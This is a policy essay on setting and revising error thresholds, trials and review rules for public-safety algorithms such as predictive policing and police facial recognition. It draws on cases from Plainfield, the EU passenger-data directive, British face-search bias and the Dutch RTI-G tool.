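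Before the purchase, the city could have used the previous year's crime figures to work out that nearly all the predictions would be wrong, and asked for far fewer. The software made 80 predictions a day, and the city had a little over one relevant crime a day. Even if every crime had matched one prediction, only about 1.4% of predictions would have been right. For the same reason, a success rate below 1% doesn't by itself show that the software is bad at ranking places. The Markup considers the 10% figure less useful, because officers are supposed to visit the predicted places before a crime happens, and they would nearly always have found nothing there. That is a fair complaint about the number of predictions, but the share of crimes that the software catches is a better measure of whether it picks the right places.

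Neither figure means much without a comparison. In Seattle, half of the incidents reported over 14 years took place on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Because crime clusters so strongly, an experienced officer can also draw a decent map of where to expect it. Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a master's thesis that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from training and experience. When the department raised its concerns, the company warned that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime. Before buying a system, a police force can require that it predict crime better than a map drawn by its own officers.

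The analysis is limited to reported crimes, and in 2019 a government survey found that only 41% of victims of violence had told the police. The Markup was generous to the company in other ways, such as by drawing larger squares than the company did.

The Markup could do the analysis only because Plainfield's police hardly used the product. Officers visited 129 of the 23,760 predicted places, and the department said those visits were coincidental. If officers follow a prediction and no crime happens, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the patrol deterred the crime. Of the 38 police departments in the original investigation, only Plainfield's supplied enough patrol data to distinguish these two cases.

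The cleanest measurements of such a system therefore come after it is installed and before anyone acts on its output. A police force could run it silently for a few months, record what it would have recommended, and only then set the minimum performance. Silent trials would suit risk scores too, though a court or welfare agency that already acts on older scores would not get a completely clean result. The Australian government's *Statement 11*, part of its guidance on AI for public agencies, is compatible with this approach. It requires agencies to analyse possible harms at the design stage, and recommends that they build systems staff can calibrate at deployment.

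### Rules for air passengers

EU law already requires one kind of public-safety decision system to use criteria that officials set in advance. Under the 2016 passenger-data directive, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each country. The unit compares the data with databases of wanted people and may also check them against "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals.

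The directive sets the purposes for which the unit may use the data. The criteria must be "targeted, proportionate and specific", and may never be based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. A person must review every automatic match before the unit passes it on. Within those limits, the unit writes its own criteria in cooperation with the police and similar authorities, and must review them regularly.

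The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) but interpreted it strictly. The judges held that because the criteria must be pre-determined, a unit may not use a self-learning system that can change the assessment without human intervention or review. According to the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, that includes changes to the weight of each criterion. The judges also worried that people couldn't effectively challenge a result if nobody could explain how the software reached it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, finds the passage ambiguous and suggests that machine learning might still help set the criteria under very strict conditions.

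"Pre-determined" here means that officials settle the criteria before applying them to passengers. Units may later analyse old data to update the criteria, but no change can be made without human involvement. The court also requires each review to draw on experience to reduce false alerts "as much as possible".

That is a useful rule for any system that learns from its own results, but it would not necessarily have stopped the loop at the Dutch tax office. Officials could have met the requirement for human review by approving every retrained model, even while the training data still came from the monitoring list. The reviewer has to check where the data came from as well as what the new version does.

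The judges did not give EU countries a maximum error rate either. According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), the court noted that the system had wrongly identified five of every six people it flagged automatically, a worse share than Setting A's. The court called the number of false alerts "fairly substantial" and responded with safeguards. Units need clear criteria for the human review, passengers must be able to understand how the system works, and a court that hears a complaint must be able to examine the criteria themselves. A false match that an official discards in an office probably harms a passenger much less than a stop in the street, so relying on safeguards instead of a limit is defensible.

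National legislatures have been slow to adapt. Almost three years after the ruling, *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, was still urging them to amend their laws as soon as possible. The statement also gives an example of a rule that stays fixed while the choices made under it change. A country may apply the system to flights within the EU only if an assessment shows a threat that justifies it, and it should generally reassess its choice of flights within six months.

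### Firm rules, provisional numbers

Lawmakers or boards can start by firmly settling which uses to permit and which to ban. Toronto's board did not wait for accuracy measurements before barring predictions about whether individuals will offend, and EU lawmakers did not need a trial to rule out religion as a criterion for passengers. The definitions will be hard to apply in borderline cases, as they have been in Toronto, but no test result can force a legislature to reopen the decision.

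Losses can also be listed early. Nobody has to run a welfare algorithm to know that a family shouldn't lose its income because of a mistake in another agency's database. The constraints that prevent a loss are less certain, since analysts will overlook some hazards. Leveson and Thomas say that hazards "need not be set in stone" at the start, and the "1x1" box shows why they shouldn't be. An operator should be free to add a constraint when it finds a new hazard, but it should remove one only with the agreement of whoever approved the list of losses.

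Before purchase, a public body can define a false alert, choose the denominator for the error rate, list the groups for which it wants separate results, and specify the test and the comparison that the system must beat. It has to wait for a silent trial before setting the error limit. Officials who have seen the results may then choose a limit that suits them, as Philadelphia's probation leaders did.

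A city could reduce that danger by fixing the error-cost ratio before the trial. Suppose it decides to accept at most 20 extra false alerts for each extra wanted person found. In the invented example, Setting A would pass on the street where 20 wanted people walk by each day, but the operator would have to use Setting B where only two do. The same political decision leads to different thresholds on different streets, and nobody has to guess them in advance. If the city regretted that limit after seeing the trial results, it could change it, but it would have to do so openly and explain why.

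Stopping conditions should be set before launch, even when their numbers are guesses. After launch, an operator has trained staff, a contract and some arrests to point to, and will find reasons to carry on. A guess that is too strict leads to a pause and a public discussion, though some wanted people may go undetected during the pause. Some stopping conditions don't need a guess. Plainfield's contract priced a second year of predictions at $15,500, and the city could have agreed at the outset to pay it only if the software found more crimes in a silent trial than its own officers' map did.

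## How should the criteria be revised once the system operates?

A public-safety decision system can meet every criterion at launch and fail some a year later, for example because the vendor has updated the software or the operator has moved cameras to a darker street. The criteria can also turn out to be badly chosen, or a new government may want different ones even if the system works as promised. Who should act depends on which of these has happened.

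| What has happened | Who should act | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The system no longer meets its criteria, for example because false alerts doubled after an update | The operator, who should pause or tighten it straight away and tell whoever approved it | Recent false alerts, test results for missed cases, and complaints, with separate figures for each group |
| The system meets its criteria but they were wrong, for example because they treat a false alert as a short delay and officers hold people for hours | Whoever set the criteria, with advice from the operator and an independent tester | What happened to people after an alert, and what other settings would have done |
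| The politics has changed, for example because voters no longer want the police to look for people who have overstayed a visa | The legislature, or the board or council with authority over the operator | How many false alerts and missed cases each option would bring |

An operator that breaches a limit will be tempted to argue that the limit was wrong. The operator will sometimes be right, but it should bring the system back within the limit while someone else considers the argument.

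### What should trigger a review?

The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) advises forces to set minimum performance levels for their tools. A breach should trigger human review, retesting, retraining and a return to the force's ethics committee. The paper also advises forces to retest tools regularly even without a breach, watch for supplier upgrades, and give staff and the public a way to escalate complaints. Forces should work out in advance which other systems would be affected if they switched a tool off.

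These precautions are sensible but only advisory. The force chooses the trigger levels itself, and the ethics committee usually has no power to stop it. The precautions also mainly suit a system whose performance has declined, because retraining the software won't help if it works as the force specified but the specification was wrong.

Choosing a trigger level involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing a threshold. In the invented example, Setting B raised about five false alerts a day. Suppose a city approves the system at that rate, and the force reviews it whenever there are ten or more false alerts in a day. Chance alone would trigger a review about once a month. If the average doubled to ten a day, nearly half of all days would still have fewer than ten.

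Weekly counts work much better. The force would expect 35 false alerts a week, and a trigger at 50 would go off by chance in about one week in 100. A doubled error rate would almost always set it off within a week. If a small minority accounts for only one false alert a day, or seven a week, a trigger at 14 would go off by chance about as rarely, but it would miss a doubled rate nearly half the time. The people for whom the software works worst may therefore wait longest for a review, unless the force also runs regular tests on recruited participants.

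From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk police systems to collect data on performance throughout each system's life, though police forces don't have to hand over sensitive operational data. If a system becomes dangerous in use, the operator must suspend it and inform the vendor and the authorities. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the vendor didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. A force that lowered its alert threshold within a range the vendor had already documented would probably not need a new assessment, even if false alerts rose tenfold.

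Congress amended American medical-device law in December 2022 to let makers get future changes approved in advance. A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device, describing the intended changes, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but must generally go back to the agency for significant changes outside the plan.

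An approving body could let a police force install any new version of its software that, in a fixed test, finds at least as many wanted people as the current version and wrongly flags no more people from any group. The software could then improve quickly while the criteria stayed the same.

### One threshold, raised and lowered

Britain had few such arrangements in 2024, when police chiefs learned that face searches on the Police National Database were biased. Home Office tests after an upgrade in 2021 had already found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false matches for women than for men and performance that varied between racial groups, as Wilding and Boffey report. Police use still grew, from nearly 20,000 searches in 2021 to 85,000 in 2022, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026).

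The Home Office commissioned independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers first heard of the bias that October, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister (Jones, 2026). Wilding and Boffey found that police chiefs had learned of it in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the country, ordered a higher threshold and reversed the decision the following month. The police inspectorate dates the reversal to November, which suggests the council ordered the increase in October.

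With the higher threshold, only a quarter as many searches returned a possible match. Forces complained that the change had spoiled "a once effective tactic", and the council gave way.

According to *Police*, a March 2026 answer (Jones, 2026), the Home Office gives no guidance on thresholds. One chief constable, not elected politicians, sets the threshold for every force on the council's behalf, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. When journalists asked for the current threshold, neither the council nor the Home Office would tell them.

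The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and the Home Office published it that December, 21 months after the first findings. The ICO had learned of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2025), another ministerial answer, says the government briefed the ICO before publication. The two accounts are compatible, but the briefing came much too late for the regulator to influence the decision.

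Four local police and crime commissioners and deputies, whose job is to hold forces to account, made a similar complaint in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). They objected that nobody had told the affected communities or leading figures in the sector about failures known "for some time". They also said that the absence of evidence of harm to any individual was "more by luck than design".

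The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says the police responded by reissuing training and guidance and updating their equality assessments. It doesn't mention that the police had raised the threshold and then lowered it again, which the public learned from journalists a few days later.

### Was the human check good enough?

The police thought the lower threshold was acceptable because a trained operator and an investigator are both supposed to look at every match, and the police must find other evidence before acting on one. By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches to the council.

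In January 2026 officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, from Southampton, after software matched him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. He spent ten hours in a cell. Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, later wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology, but denied racial profiling, saying officers had compared the pictures themselves. According to Wilding, Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had mistaken him for a suspect in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

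One case can't show how often this happens. The inspectorate could not determine with certainty whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that it found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. In a Home Office survey of people who use the database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face matching in the past year, according to Biometric Update. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the true share could be quite different. Still, an operator that uses a human check to justify a looser setting should first have to test that check.

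### The settings in between

The council apparently considered one higher threshold and one lower one. The National Physical Laboratory tested five, including the options in between. In the table below, the second column covers searches for people who are in the database, and the next three cover searches for people who aren't. The last column gives the error-cost ratio for each step down, assuming half of all searches are for people in the database.

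| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all searches | Searches for white men | Searches for Black women | Extra wrong matches per extra person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0% | 9.9% | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 38.5% | about 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 71.6% | about 65 |

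According to the Home Office, when the person is in the database, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at the threshold the police use. In these tests it reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so the undisclosed threshold is probably in that range. A reviewer looking at the table would ask why the police had not chosen 0.85, which finds nearly as many people with far fewer errors.

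The laboratory used mostly clear photographs of recruited participants, while the police often search with stills from security cameras, which may score much lower even when the match is right. That could explain why the higher threshold lost so many leads. But the police database is also roughly a hundred times larger than the 180,000 or so images the laboratory searched, so a wrong face has many more chances to score highly. Nobody can tell which difference matters more without checking a sample of real searches to see which matches were correct. In 2026 inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used face searches.

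The same tests can also help a reviewer predict who will bear the errors. Black women account for about 1% of arrests in the national figures the laboratory used. If police searches followed the same proportions, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong faces returned at a threshold of 0.70, while White men would account for 69% of searches and 29% of the wrong faces.

### May an operator loosen a criterion alone?

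There was no published limit for the council to break when it lowered the threshold. Hanson says independent testing helps ensure that the police use algorithms at settings where statistically significant bias is negligible. If using only such settings had been a binding criterion, the council would have breached it by returning to the lower threshold.

Police can reasonably argue that they need to revise the criteria themselves. A force that loses three-quarters of its leads can't wait a year for Parliament, and a suspect who stays free in the meantime may hurt someone. Officers also know better than outsiders which leads are useful.

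But the police learn about one kind of error much more readily than the other. Investigators notice immediately when searches stop returning names, while people the software wrongly names may never find out. Even Choudhury learned the reason for his arrest only after he complained. An operator that can loosen its own limits will therefore tend to loosen them, even if everyone acts in good faith. It makes sense to let operators tighten a criterion immediately but require approval from whoever set it before they loosen it.

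An objection to this rule is that tightening also does harm. In the invented example, moving from Setting A to Setting B spares about 45 people a false alert but misses three more wanted people, and a victim of one of those three might well prefer Setting A. The operator should therefore have to report a tightening as promptly as a request to loosen, and estimate how many more cases it will miss.

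Operators may also hesitate to tighten a limit if they can't easily reverse the change. The police chiefs might never have tried the higher threshold in 2024 if they had expected to need permission to go back. The approving body could reduce this hesitation by committing to choose between the old and new limits by a fixed date, say within three months, and to publish its reasons. Operators could then try a tighter limit with less risk, but the decision to keep it would not depend on complaints from inside the police.

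The revision process needs an exception for emergencies. After a terrorist attack, a police force might want to lower the threshold for a day to look for a few suspects. The approving body could allow this in advance, provided that the change expires automatically and the force reports what happened. A written rationale like the one South Wales Police ask for isn't enough if only the force reads it.

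The rule has to cover more than thresholds. Wilding reports that South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd in a list of suggested matches. A force that lets its staff look at 50 suggestions instead of ten has loosened its system without changing the threshold. Adding people to a watchlist or searching passport photographs as well as custody pictures can have the same effect. A workable test is whether a change would increase the expected number of people wrongly flagged or expose new groups to that risk.

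Restarting a paused system is also a way of loosening its safety criteria. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that one of the studies behind the pause found the cameras significantly more likely to pick out Black people than others. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the force last used the cameras on 26 August 2025 and that the public learned of the pause from an ICO audit. By 20 March 2026, Essex was preparing to start again after revising its policies and updating the software, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a BBC report. No law required anyone outside the force to confirm that the update had solved the problem. The government plans a regulator that could pause deployments, but it does not exist yet.

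### Audits that depend on consent

A rule about loosening the criteria is useful only if someone finds out when a force breaks it. Between 2025 and August 2026, the ICO published audits of face matching by the South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester forces. Some results were good. The forces had generally documented a lawful basis, and they didn't use more personal data than they needed in live matching. Compliance was generally better for live matching than for retrospective searches, even though live matching gets most of the public attention.

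The ICO said forces urgently needed better checks on accuracy and bias, clearer senior oversight, better staff training, better records of where images came from and tighter control over how long they kept them. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says every force should test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, whether they come from the software's design, its training data or the composition of the watchlist. If a force puts a disproportionate number of young Black men on its watchlist, they will get more of the alerts even when the facial recognition software is equally accurate for everyone, and a laboratory test of the algorithm won't reveal this.

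The forces agreed to these audits, which helps explain why they cooperated but also means the audits can't replace regular checks. The ICO has recommended that all forces use the findings, but most have not had an audit of their own, and the Metropolitan Police's was still to come in August.

Forces are also supposed to check their own searches by auditing 1% of their face-search records. According to figures LBC takes from the inspectorate's report, only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had audited enough records, ten of them more than required. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none. Nobody can tell from these returns whether changing the threshold has produced more mistakes.

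After the bias became public, Webster, the biometrics commissioner, suggested that the Home Office should consider how to promptly share research data and any known risks with regulators. A simple version would require the operator to send test results to the regulator within a fixed number of days, even if they are drafts. Draft findings can be wrong, and the laboratory's were still changing in 2024. But the Home Office was discussing remedies with the police based on those drafts, so the regulator could have read them with the same caution.

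### Nine years with one forecast

Revision can also come much too late. From 2014, Dutch police used an algorithm called RTI-G to assess who might become violent, based on gender, age and criminal record. The police required the people it flagged to cooperate and screened them more often. In August 2023, the investigative platform Follow the Money reported that the algorithm also used ethnic background, and rated people with Moroccan, Antillean or Somali backgrounds in particular as higher risks. The police withdrew it within days, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023).

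The police had planned to revalidate the 2014 tool but dropped the plan because they doubted the tool was useful. A spokeswoman said it was unclear whether officers still used it. The police stressed that they had never relied on the algorithm alone, and it may have done less harm than its critics feared. But the tool had run for nine years before journalists prompted its withdrawal. In 2020, a court ended another Dutch system, SyRI, which the government used to detect welfare fraud, by ruling that it violated European privacy rules.

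Old software can also keep error rates needlessly high. Police in New South Wales licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it before they dropped it, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 versions, the false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. British forces still search the national database with a Cognitec algorithm, and the Home Office plans to make its replacement available in 2027, three years after the laboratory's first findings. The police chiefs set no expiry date on their return to the lower threshold, although it might have been defensible as a stopgap for a few months.

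Frequent revision has its own drawbacks. Small changes rarely attract attention. If an operator raises its limit on false alerts by 10% every quarter, the limit more than doubles in two years, though no single increase seems large enough to justify a public meeting. Staff may also lose track of the current rule, and researchers can't compare one year with the next if the definition of a false alert keeps changing.

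Operators can avoid much of this by updating the software whenever a new version passes the agreed test, but revising the criteria only at scheduled reviews, unless a breach or new evidence of harm forces an earlier one. In Toronto, for example, the board reviews a high-risk tool after 15 and 27 months. At each review, the approving body should compare the current limits with those at launch, not just last year's, so that it notices gradual drift.

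The operator should also have to renew its permission each time it expires, because otherwise a tool like RTI-G can stay in use just because nobody asks about it. When the permission ends, the operator still has to deal with the scores the system has already produced. After the Dutch police withdrew RTI-G, it was unclear whether its results remained in people's files. If they did, an officer could still have treated someone as dangerous because of a forecast the police no longer trusted.
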